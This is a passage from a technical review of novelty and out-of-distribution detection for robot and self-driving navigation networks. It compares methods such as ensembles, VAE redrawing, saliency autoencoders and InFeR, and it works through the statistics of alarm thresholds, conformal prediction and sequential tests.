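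The tests on real robots were small. A drone learning to fly around a single obstacle had fewer collisions when it took uncertainty into account, especially at high speed, but it approached its target speed more slowly. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres a second, based on two training runs with the penalty and two without. By the end, both versions completed nearly 70% of their drives without a collision. All these experiments measured safety during learning, which is somewhat different from recognising an unfamiliar place after training.

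*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* tests unfamiliar conditions directly, though only in simulation and without a camera. The network receives the position and velocity of a moving obstacle that stands for a pedestrian. The planner picks the action with the lowest value of

λ_v × variance(P) + λ_c × mean(P) + λ_g × (time to goal)

where P is the predicted collision probability and the λ values are weights. The variance isn't multiplied by the robot's speed, because slowing down isn't always safe, for instance on a highway. Instead, the planner steers away from directions in which the predictions disagree. A hundred passes took an average of 32 milliseconds on a modest cloud computer, nearly the whole time between frames at 30 frames a second.

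The researchers trained the system on clean observations and then degraded them. They compared its collisions with those of the same system without the variance penalty.

| Condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
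| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in every degraded condition, but a larger rise didn't always mean a larger safety benefit. When observations were missing, uncertainty was more than five times its normal level, yet the penalty made little difference to collisions. The system had learned among pedestrians who cooperated in avoiding collisions, and its uncertainty didn't rise significantly when it met pedestrians who didn't. The researchers suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that this behaviour wasn't really new to the network, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when far away.

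That blind spot fits Richter and Roy's objection that such estimates may be inaccurate on very unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones a robot needs them for. Training makes the networks agree on familiar images but doesn't make them disagree on unfamiliar ones. If every corridor in the training data has a pale floor and dark walls, the five networks may all learn that a pale area ahead means free space. They would then all predict, with high confidence, that a white wall is free space.

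The objection seems to apply more to dropout than to ensembles. *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification* reports that, in tests with agents that learn by trial and error, ensembles reliably detected unfamiliar situations but concrete dropout, a version of dropout that adjusts its own rate, did not.

### Redrawing the unfamiliar image

McAllister and colleagues accept that averaging over weights doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect Bayesian average describes only how well the data determine the weights for familiar inputs. Their solution is to turn the unfamiliar image into several familiar ones and check whether the collision predictor gives the same answer for all of them.

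The redrawing uses a variational autoencoder. This is an autoencoder that assigns each image a range of possible codes, with an average and a spread for each number in the code. The researchers trained one with 32-number codes on familiar images. During a drive, the method works like this:

1. The encoder converts the camera image into a range of codes.
2. The program draws codes at random from that range.
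3. The decoder turns each code into a picture. Because it trained only on familiar images, the picture usually looks like one of them.
4. The collision predictor receives each picture along with the planned actions, and estimates the time until a collision. With an ensemble, dropout or Bayesian weights, the program also samples the predictor's weights.
5. From 100 such estimates, the program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ − βσ is less than two seconds, the robot asks a person to take over.

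A higher β makes the robot more cautious. In symbols, the prediction is

p(y | x*, A) = ∭ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) p(x | z) p(z | x*) dw dx dz

where x* is the camera image, z is a code and x is a redrawn picture. Reading from right to left, the formula takes the codes that could describe the camera image, the familiar pictures that each code could produce, and the weights that fit the training data. It then averages the collision predictions over all the combinations, giving the most plausible ones the most weight.

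Suppose a robot trained under white ceilings drives under a black one. The redrawn pictures have white ceilings and give predicted times to collision of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 seconds. With β = 1, the cautious estimate is about 4.8 seconds, so the robot continues. If the robot meets a traffic cone instead, the three pictures might show a box, a chair leg and bare floor, with predicted times of 1, 2 and 6 seconds. The mean is 3 seconds, but the standard deviation is 2.2 seconds, so the cautious estimate is 0.8 seconds and the robot asks for help.

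The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images vary in the same underlying ways, such as corridor layout and obstacle positions. It also relies on an encoder trained only on familiar images. If the encoder misses the cone and every redrawn picture shows bare floor, the predictions will agree and the robot will hit the cone. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may be unreliable on unfamiliar images and offer no guarantee.

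The first tests were in simulation. When the walls and floors had new textures but the layout was unchanged, redrawing improved the results of every type of collision predictor. When the new environment contained traffic cones, redrawing improved results mainly at settings where the car rarely asked for help. In an example drive, the uncertainty was low in the training environment and rose when a cone came into view.

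### The real-car test

The main test used recordings from a small radio-controlled car. The training data were 53,018 short motions from one building, each with a camera image and the 16 steering actions that followed. The test data were 29,138 motions from another building with different hallways, floors and walls. McAllister and colleagues measured the share of crashes each method would have prevented at different levels of autonomy, meaning the share of time the car drives without help.

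The "novelty score alone" is the variational autoencoder's negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the model accounts for an image. The first row is calculated for comparison. A car that stops at random 10% of the time should avoid about 10% of its crashes.

| Method | 50% autonomy | 70% autonomy | 90% autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at random | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
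| Single collision predictor | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Single predictor with redrawing | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Dropout | 82.0% | 74.9% | 56.8% |
| Dropout with redrawing | 88.9% | 79.1% | 56.6% |
| Bayesian weights | 83.2% | 76.5% | 56.3% |
| Bayesian weights with redrawing | 89.1% | 79.5% | 56.1% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with redrawing | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

The novelty score did worse than stopping at random at every level of autonomy. At 50% autonomy, it would have stopped the car for the most novel half of the images and prevented only 23.6% of the crashes. About three quarters of the crashes must have followed images in the more familiar half, so stopping for those images instead would have made the car much safer. The paper doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that a plain, easily reconstructed wall or door often fills the view just before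 a crash.

Adding the novelty score to a collision predictor also made the predictor worse. McAllister and colleagues searched for the best combinations of novelty and collision thresholds. At 80% autonomy, the combined rule averted 35.5% of crashes in the new building, while the single collision predictor alone averted 64.9%.

Most of the benefit came from collision prediction itself. At 90% autonomy, the single predictor averted about half the crashes without estimating model uncertainty. The ensemble added another 14.5 percentage points. Disagreement among its networks was useful even in a building none of them had seen, which counts against a strong version of Richter and Roy's objection. Dropout and Bayesian weights both beat the single predictor at 90% autonomy but did slightly worse than it at 50%.

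Redrawing helped most when the car asked for help often. At 50% autonomy, it cut the share of missed crashes from 10.4% to 8.6% for the ensemble and from 18.0% to 11.1% for dropout. At 90% autonomy, it did not help the ensemble, whose result fell from 65.2% to 64.0%, and it barely changed the results of the other predictors. This is a serious limitation, because few operators would accept a robot that needs a person half the time. In this test, the evidence for redrawing an image is much weaker than the evidence for training several networks.

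All these percentages come from recorded data, and the car never acted on the alarms. McAllister and colleagues assumed that a person's intervention always prevents the crash, but a person with two seconds' warning may react too late. The test also covers only one pair of buildings and a slow indoor car.

### A defence of the plain novelty score

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Richter and Roy. They use novelty to decide which policy should drive in a given type of environment, whereas the real-car test measures how well a score identifies dangerous moments within a new building. Every test image came from an unfamiliar building, so a perfect novelty detector would have raised an alarm on all of them, averting every crash but leaving the car with no autonomy. How the score ranks these images is weak evidence of how well it can tell one building from another. An alarm is also less disruptive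 in their system, since the robot slows down instead of waiting for a person.

This defence works only if the score can distinguish a new type of environment from a familiar one. McAllister and colleagues found that the scores of images from the training and test buildings overlapped considerably. Averaging over a long run of images might still separate two buildings if one has consistently higher scores, and this would be fast enough for switching between policies. It would be too slow when the danger is a single unfamiliar obstacle in an otherwise ordinary corridor.

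Switching also has risks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* describes a robot approaching a pedestrian whom the navigation network would pass on the left and the safety controller on the right. If the robot switches gradually by blending the two commands, it may drive straight into the pedestrian.

### Scoring the pixels that the steering network uses

Chen and colleagues keep the autoencoder but give it only the visual information the steering network relies on. The colour of a shop sign or the shape of a cloud shouldn't affect steering, so a change in either shouldn't affect the novelty score.

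VisualBackProp finds the pixels that contributed most to the steering decision. The deeper layers of an image network respond to meaningful features, such as the edge of a road, but record their positions only coarsely. Earlier layers record positions precisely but respond to all sorts of detail. VisualBackProp enlarges the deep layers' responses step by step and combines them with those of the earlier layers. The result is a saliency map, a greyscale picture in which the most relevant pixels are bright.

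To check that these maps reflect what a network has learned, the researchers compared a steering network trained on the correct steering angles with one trained on random angles. Only the first network's map highlighted features such as the road's edge.

The autoencoder then learns to rebuild the saliency maps of familiar images. An unfamiliar scene should produce a garbled map that the autoencoder can't rebuild. Chen and colleagues also replaced the squared error with structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two images in small windows of 11 by 11 pixels:

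SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is the variance of its pixels, σ_xy is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The value is 1 for identical windows and about 0 when their patterns are unrelated. The formula combines the correlation that Pomerleau used in 1992 with penalties for differences in brightness and contrast.

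An invented example shows why this suits saliency maps, which are mostly black with a few bright lines. Take a window of 100 pixels.

| Original | Rebuilt version | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | The same ten pixels at 0.5, the rest at 0 | 0.025 | 0.64 |
| Ten pixels at 0.3, the rest at 0 | Every pixel at 0.03 | 0.008 | 0 |

In the upper row, the autoencoder reproduces a bright line in the right place but too faintly. In the lower row, it omits a faint line completely. The second result has the lower squared error because the missing line was faint to begin with, but its SSIM score is zero because none of the pattern remains.

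SSIM also penalises blur heavily, so an autoencoder trained with it learned to reconstruct familiar maps sharply. Its reconstructions of unfamiliar maps stayed blurred, whereas training with squared error had blurred familiar and unfamiliar images equally.

After training on the Mountain View road images, the autoencoder had an average SSIM of about 0.7 on new images from the same collection and almost 0 on images from the indoor track. It classified all 500 track images in the test as novel. Squared error separated the two collections better on saliency maps than on the original images, and SSIM on saliency maps separated them best. The researchers didn't compare this with SSIM on the original images, so it's unclear how much the maps contributed to the final result.

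A harder test used road images with added noise. SSIM could separate the noisy images from the clean ones and squared error could not, but the gap was smaller than the one between the two collections. Lane markings were still visible through the noise, so the saliency maps kept some of their usual pattern.

Telling a public road from an indoor model track is easy, and neither test measured steering. Chen and colleagues say they don't try to determine whether the steering network's output is correct. Their score is relevant to the task only in that it is based on the pixels the network uses. If the network doesn't respond to an obstacle, the saliency map may omit it, and the obstacle then won't affect the score.

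### Predicting the steering error

In 2020, Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, dropped the reconstruction and trained a second network to predict how far off the steering would be. It takes the saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer, and outputs an estimate of

n(x) = |y − p(x)|

where p(x) is the predicted steering angle and y is the correct one. The correct angle is known during training, so the second network can learn which combinations of map and internal values go with large errors.

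A well-trained steering network makes few large errors on its own training images, so the researchers created more by changing every pixel's value slightly in whichever direction increased the steering error. Such changes can be too small to see but still have a large effect on the predicted steering angle. In one example, an altered picture of a straight road changed the prediction from 0 to 26 degrees.

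The error predictor could separate these altered images from the originals, while the autoencoders could not. This comparison favours the error predictor, since it had trained on the same kind of alteration. A brightness test is more informative because the training had not included artificially brightened images. As the researchers brightened road images to imitate strong sunlight, the actual and predicted steering errors both rose, but the autoencoders' reconstruction errors did not reflect the change.

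The error predictor learns from errors on familiar images and slightly altered versions of them, so its predictions may still be inaccurate in a place that looks completely different. But Chen and colleagues found that it recognised images from other driving collections as unfamiliar about as well as the autoencoders did. One autoencoder failed this test, giving the plain indoor track a lower reconstruction error than the road images it had trained on.

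### A score inside the navigation network

InFeR, whose monitoring loop runs on a four-legged robot, builds the novelty score into the navigation network. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate detector may not capture the network's weaknesses, so they retrain the network on its original demonstrations with an added penalty.

The penalty comes from an idea called the information bottleneck. Let O be the camera observation, Z the network's feature vector and A the action. Training tries to maximise

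I(A; Z) − β × I(Z; O)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The feature vector should reveal as much as possible about the right action and as little as possible about everything else in the image. The number β sets the balance between these aims.

Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so the researchers use an approximation. The network's encoder turns an image o into a bell curve q(z | o) over possible feature vectors, and training maximises the average of

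log p(a | z) − β × KL[q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I)]

The first term rewards the network for choosing the same action as the human demonstrator. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The encoder can keep a detail of the image only by moving its output away from the standard Gaussian, which is penalized, so training discourages it from keeping details that don't help predict the action.

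After training, the divergence itself is the novelty score. If the bell curve has mean m and standard deviation s for one number in the feature vector, that number contributes

½ × (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number with m = 0.5 and s = 0.8 adds about 0.17 to the score, while one with m = 4 and the same s adds about 8. Because m is squared, the score behaves much like a squared Mahalanobis distance in a space where training has gathered familiar images around zero.

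As with an ordinary autoencoder, training doesn't require the score to be high for unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues say only that such images are likely to diverge. The encoder may also discard a feature that never mattered in the demonstrations but matters in a new place, much as Li and colleagues' classifier never learned to tell dogs from cats.

InFeR uses Grad-CAM to find the cause of an alarm. The encoder's last layer consists of several feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where in the image some pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the novelty score depends on each map, adds up the maps weighted by that dependence, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heatmap of the regions that raised the score. A later version, Grad-CAM++, weights each location separately and finds the cause noticeably better.

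### InFeR against five other detectors

Wang and colleagues recorded 180 ten-second drives with three cameras. Half were normal, and the other half had a failure at the eight-second mark. The failures were divided equally among blacked-out images, blocked paths and moving obstacles that suddenly appeared at close range. Half of all drives took place in new office and garden environments, and the rest in new areas that resembled the training data. A failure counted as detected if the monitor flagged any frame from the eight-second mark onwards. Each method's threshold could vary during a drive.

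The five comparison methods were a normalising flow, random network distillation, an ordinary autoencoder like Richter and Roy's, and two scores from a single variational autoencoder. Those two scores were the reconstruction error and the same divergence that InFeR uses.

Wang and colleagues built InFeR into two navigation networks. The version based on DECISION, a network that follows paths and remembers earlier frames, detected failures best by a clear margin. They attribute its advantage over the version without memory to the extra information in a sequence of frames. Memory may therefore explain part of its lead over the five other detectors.

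The two scores from the variational autoencoder make a cleaner comparison because they come from the same trained network. The divergence was better than the reconstruction error at both detecting and locating failures. The reconstruction methods had trouble with blocked paths that had few visual features and sometimes raised false alarms on fine texture.

Training on actions helped more with locating the cause of a failure than with detecting it. Wang and colleagues say that methods using only images detected failures about as well as InFeR. But when a closed door blocked the path, InFeR highlighted the door, while the variational autoencoder's heatmap highlighted irrelevant texture on the floor. InFeR was also oversensitive to obstacles such as chairs and tables, and sometimes raised an alarm too early.

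### Robot trials

The robot trials tested detection and recovery together, with 20 trials for each type of failure. Each failure began after about eight seconds of normal driving. The trials used two versions of InFeR, one based on DECISION and the other on GNM, a network that drives towards a place shown in a goal picture. "Handled" means that the robot detected the failure and then either recovered or correctly asked for help when recovery was impossible. For comparison, a "blind" version of the path follower ignored the heatmap and chose its recovery moves at random.

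| Failure | Path follower: detected | Path follower: handled | Blind version: handled | Goal seeker: detected | Goal seeker: handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out cameras | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 100% | 95% | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| Blocked path with a way out | 100% | 75% | 55% | not tested | not tested |
| Moving obstacle at close range | 90% | 85% | 55% | 90% | 70% |
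| Unreachable goal | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100% | 95% |

The detection rates are high, but 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true miss rate of about 14%. The researchers also chose failures that were clearly absent from the training data, so the trials provide little evidence about mistakes in familiar scenes. They report no false alarm rate for the robot trials.

Both versions of the path follower detected 18 of the 20 moving obstacles, but the one that used the heatmap recovered in 17 of those cases and the blind one in 11. Random moves can eventually free a robot from a static obstacle, but there is little time for trial and error when a person is walking past.

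Adding the bottleneck lowered the path follower's success rate from 90% to 80% on one of two standard navigation tasks and left it at 90% on the other. Wang and colleagues consider this loss minimal, but it would matter for a robot that rarely encounters the kind of failure InFeR detects.

In a longer demonstration, the path follower completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park without human help. It recovered after getting stuck among obstacles, driving into a corner, and heading towards a type of railing that was not in its training data.

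Recovery failed most often when the path was blocked but there was a way out. The path follower detected all 20 of these failures but escaped from only 15. In some cases the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and the robot turned back towards where it had been stuck. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the recovery program a memory or smoothing the heatmap over time. The goal seeker had more trouble with moving obstacles. It handled 14 of 20 and took 8.6 seconds on average to recover, compared with 2.2 seconds for the path follower. Its feature maps are coarser, which makes the cause harder to locate, and its novelty score probably falls more slowly after the obstacle has gone.

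## Turning a score into an alarm

Designers usually have to choose a monitor's threshold using only familiar images, so they can control how often the monitor raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a real danger.

### The percentile rule

Richter and Roy's threshold is the 99th percentile of the training scores, so about 1% of familiar frames should exceed it. In practice the share is often higher, because an autoencoder usually rebuilds its training images a little better than new ones. Taking the percentile from a calibration set avoids this error.

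Even if the actual false-alarm rate is 1%, a robot that processes 10 frames a second in entirely familiar surroundings flags about 360 frames an hour. If one frame in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of those, only about 9% of the flagged frames are unfamiliar.

| | Frames in an hour | Flagged frames |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 36 | 34 |
| Familiar | 35,964 | 360 |

Only 34 of the 394 flagged frames, or about 9%, are actually unfamiliar. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would cut false alarms to about 36 an hour, but it would also miss more unfamiliar frames. That threshold is also hard to estimate, since only one image in a calibration set of 1,000 should score above it.

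### Waiting for several high scores

Many monitors wait for a run of flagged frames, so that a single odd frame doesn't interrupt the robot. Consecutive frames usually look alike, so a run of false flags is more likely than it would be if the frames were independent. If they were independent and 1% of familiar frames exceeded the threshold, the probability of three in a row doing so would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 10 frames a second, that would be one false alarm every 28 hours.

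This multiplication is valid only if the frames are independent, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept each recorded drive whole when they split their data, so that near-copies of the test frames would not end up in the training set.

If something in a familiar scene gives one frame a high novelty score, it is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, show a simulated drive in which a speed limit sign made familiar frames look unusual until the car had passed it.

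Suppose that after one flagged frame, the next is flagged 90% of the time. The hour's 360 flagged frames then fall into about 36 runs, averaging ten frames each, and 81% of the runs reach the third frame, which triggers an alarm. The robot has about 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times the rate calculated by multiplying the per-frame probabilities. It is safer to estimate the rate by running the complete rule, including the wait, on recordings of familiar drives and counting the alarms.

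Waiting also means the robot travels farther before it raises an alarm. The figures in the table are based on 10 frames a second and are counted from the first high score. Computing time and braking distance add to them.

| Rule | Delay | Robot at 1 m/s | Car at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high score | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| Three in a row | 0.2 s | 0.2 m | 5 m |
| Ten in a row | 0.9 s | 0.9 m | 22.5 m |

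Another option is to average the last ten scores and raise an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. The more unfamiliar the scene, the sooner the alarm. If familiar scores are about 1 and the threshold is 2, a jump to 3 takes six frames to raise an alarm, while a jump to 12 does so at once. But a single frame with an abnormally high score can also trigger it.

Neither rule detects a camera that gets stuck on a familiar image, because every frame scores normally. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores short video clips instead of single frames. It speeds up, shuffles or reverses each clip, and a network trained on familiar clips predicts which change was made. The network's error is the novelty score. Reversing a clip of identical frames changes nothing, so the network cannot identify the change. Two detectors that scored single frames did poorly on simulated stuck-camera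 clips.

### Conformal prediction

A percentile estimated from a small calibration set can be very inaccurate. Split conformal prediction corrects for the size of the set and gives a threshold with a provable bound on the false-alarm rate. It assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely.

1. Compute the novelty scores of n familiar images that the scoring program didn't train on, and choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α.
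2. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score.
3. Rank a new familiar image's score among all n + 1 scores. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, ignoring ties.
4. The new score passes the threshold only if its rank is above k. The probability of this is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α.

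With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and a new image of a familiar scene has a 5% chance of scoring above it.

If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 5% bound requires at least 19 calibration scores, and a 1% bound requires at least 99.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. A set of 99 may contain few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. If the scores are independent, the actual rate falls between about 2% and 9% for nine out of ten sets of this size, and larger sets narrow that range.

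The guarantee covers false alarms on data like the calibration set, but not missed detections. A program that gave every image a random score would satisfy it, flagging 5% of familiar images but also only 5% of unfamiliar ones. Detecting more of the unfamiliar images requires a score that separates them from familiar ones.

### Thresholds for a whole run

A 5% bound for each frame isn't much use to a robot that sees hundreds of frames per run. If frames were independent, 99% of 100-frame runs would contain at least one false alarm. The trajectory version of conformal prediction bounds the false alarms for the whole run instead. Wang and colleagues use it to set InFeR's thresholds:

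1. Divide the familiar runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ_t at each time step t.
3. For each run j in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score s rises above the mean: d_j = max over t of (s_j,t − μ_t).
4. Choose a width w from these m deviations with the same rule as before, taking the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest.
5. During a new run, raise an alarm if the score at step t exceeds μ_t + w.

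A new run raises an alarm only if its largest deviation exceeds w. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their largest deviations, and by the ranking argument, the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most α.

Suppose a robot's mean score is 1 in a corridor, 3 as it passes through a doorway, and 1 again afterwards. Four runs in the second group have largest deviations of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. With α = 0.2, the rule gives the fourth deviation, 1.2. Adding this to the means gives thresholds of 2.2, 4.2 and 2.2, so a score of 3 raises an alarm in the corridor but not in the doorway.

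In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the method on robot arms, and in some tests they also widen the band at steps where familiar runs vary more. In one simulated task, where a successful run lasted about 151 steps, an earlier detector with a fixed threshold took an average of 352 steps to raise an alarm. A detector using the same kind of score with a time-varying band took an average of 119. The time-varying band led to earlier alarms in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy fell in three.

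Varying the threshold over time makes sense for an arm that folds a towel, because each stage of folding comes at roughly the same time in every run. Wang and colleagues cut long drives into segments of equal length, so the 40th frame of one segment has no particular relation to the 40th frame of another. With enough segments, the mean would be nearly flat and the band would be close to a single fixed threshold.

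Real robots also produce few runs to calibrate with. In their real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues used 12 to 23 successful runs to set the band's width, with α at 0.05. Five of the eight calibration groups had fewer than 19 runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With 12 runs, even setting the width by the largest deviation only limits the rate to 1 in 13, or about 8%.

In their tests, most scoring methods did worse when new data differed from the calibration set. The researchers changed the real arms' surroundings, for example by crumpling the towel and placing a spatula beside it, but kept the thresholds from the original setting. Some methods then flagged nearly every successful run, though Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting,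 but a robot that has just entered an unfamiliar place has no such runs.

### Segments of the same drive

Wang and colleagues argue that their segments are exchangeable because they don't overlap and each score depends only on images from its own segment, but this is not sufficient. Segments from the same drive share the weather, the building and the state of the camera, so their scores are likely to be more alike than scores from different drives. A new drive doesn't share these conditions with any of the calibration segments.

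In an extreme case, conditions on the day determine the score almost completely, so all segments of a drive score about the same. Suppose there are ten calibration drives, each cut into ten segments. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest of the 100 scores, which comes from the highest-scoring drive. A new drive has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above all ten. The false alarm rate is therefore about 9% instead of 5%, and the false alarms all occur on the few drives where every segment raises one.

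The fix is to treat each whole drive as one calibration example and use its largest deviation. Setting the width for a 5% bound then requires at least 19 drives, however many frames they contain. Even whole drives are exchangeable with future drives only if both come from the same mix of places, seasons and equipment.

It is unclear how much this matters for InFeR in practice. Wang and colleagues compared detectors over the full range of α, which shows how well the scores separate failures from normal driving, but not whether setting α to 5% would give 5% false alarms.

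### Adding up evidence over time

A rule that counts flagged frames ignores how high each score is. Sequential tests use this information by first converting each score to a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. Kaur and colleagues compute it as

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ new score + 1) / (n + 1)

For a familiar image, the probability that p is below 0.05 is at most 5%. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out both additions of 1, which matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration scores, their p-value is zero whenever the new score is higher than all ten, which happens for one in 11 familiar images.

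Multiplying p-values is wrong even if the frames are independent. Two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, but two independent familiar frames give a product that low about 5.6% of the time. Fisher's method makes the correction. For N independent p-values with product t, the combined p-value is

t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

Fisher's method fails when frames resemble each other. Ten copies of a frame with p = 0.1 contain no more evidence than one copy, but the method combines them into a p-value of 0.0008. If every group of ten frames consisted of copies, a monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate would raise false alarms on 21% of the familiar groups.

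Kaur and colleagues use Fisher's method to combine p-values from several randomly altered copies of one clip instead of from successive frames. They treat these p-values as independent, which seems doubtful because an unusual but familiar clip could lower all of them together.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends their method and uses other rules, including averages and the Bonferroni method, to combine the results from overlapping windows. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. The result is valid however similar the windows are, but detection becomes harder. With 100 windows and a 5% limit, one window must have a p-value below 0.0005, which requires at least 2,000 calibration scores.

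Cai and Koutsoukos use a martingale, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the images are unfamiliar. After each p-value, the program multiplies the money by

ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%. Cai and Koutsoukos average the result over all values of ε, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

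The game stops being fair when frames resemble each other. A sign with p = 0.04 multiplies the money by 2.5, and ten nearly identical frames of it multiply the money by about 9,500. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the martingale would keep growing even on familiar video, and they built two detectors to limit the problem:

- One uses a variational autoencoder to rebuild each frame several times, and computes a martingale from those versions alone. It then keeps a running total, S = max(0, previous S + log M − δ), where M is the martingale and δ is an allowance for normal variation. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. The versions all come from the same frame, so their p-values aren't truly independent either.
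- The other uses Deep SVDD scores and computes the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames, so old evidence drops out.

The researchers tested both on a simulated car that starts at 90 to 100 km/h and brakes for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. The distance-estimating network had been trained in no more than light rain. In 92 of the 200 drives, the rain gradually became heavier than that. The table shows three of the settings they tried.

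| Detector | False alarms in 108 familiar drives | Missed in 92 unfamiliar drives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 versions | 0 | 0 | 18.7 frames |
| Deep SVDD, 20-frame window, lower threshold | 1 | 0 | 12.0 frames |
| Deep SVDD, 20-frame window, higher threshold | 0 | 0 | 13.3 frames |

At 20 frames a second, a delay of 13.3 frames is 0.67 seconds, or about 17 metres of travel at 90 km/h. Part of the delay is harmless, because the rain had only just passed the training limit when the count began.

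The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so the thresholds don't come from the theory. The familiar drive they show in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were about as long, all 108 familiar drives add up to only 13 minutes.

The two detectors also differ in computing time. Deep SVDD took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten versions. With twenty, it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

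The same detectors also flagged many harmless scenes. In another simulation, black lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving car. Both detectors raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69.

### Watching the cost instead of the image

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring safety directly instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a detector that ignores the images and uses the robot's performance. Each trial receives a penalty between 0 and 1. A robot arm receives a penalty of 1 if it fails to pick up an object properly, and a drone's penalty rises as it passes closer to an obstacle.

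The training method produces an upper bound B on the average cost in familiar environments, which holds with probability 1 − δ. The robot then completes n trials in new environments and computes their average cost, C. The detector declares the environments unfamiliar if

C − B − √[ln(1/δ′) / (2n)] > 0

The square-root term allows for the chance that a small number of trials is unrepresentative. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

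In the robot-arm test, B was 0.1 and the false alarm limit was 5%, with δ at 0.01. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Trials | Allowance for bad luck | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 23 |

After training on mugs, the real arm needed three attempts at picking up bowls before the detector raised an alarm.

The drone experiments show the benefit of ignoring appearance. The navigation network chose a manoeuvre from a depth image. In simulation, the researchers rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the network's average performance. Two standard scores based on the network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test groups, while Farid and colleagues' detectors flagged 0.1%. On the real drone, the detectors also raised an alarm in strong wind from a fan. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so a novelty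 score computed from that image alone could not have detected it. However, when the gaps between obstacles were narrower, the detectors didn't raise an alarm within ten trials.

Farid and colleagues also bound the chance of declaring a harmful environment familiar. This doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch harmful environments, because it has a third output, "unknown", and a detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both bounds. With B at 0.1 and the same error limits, the robot would need more than 160 trials before the detector could return "familiar", even if every trial succeeded.

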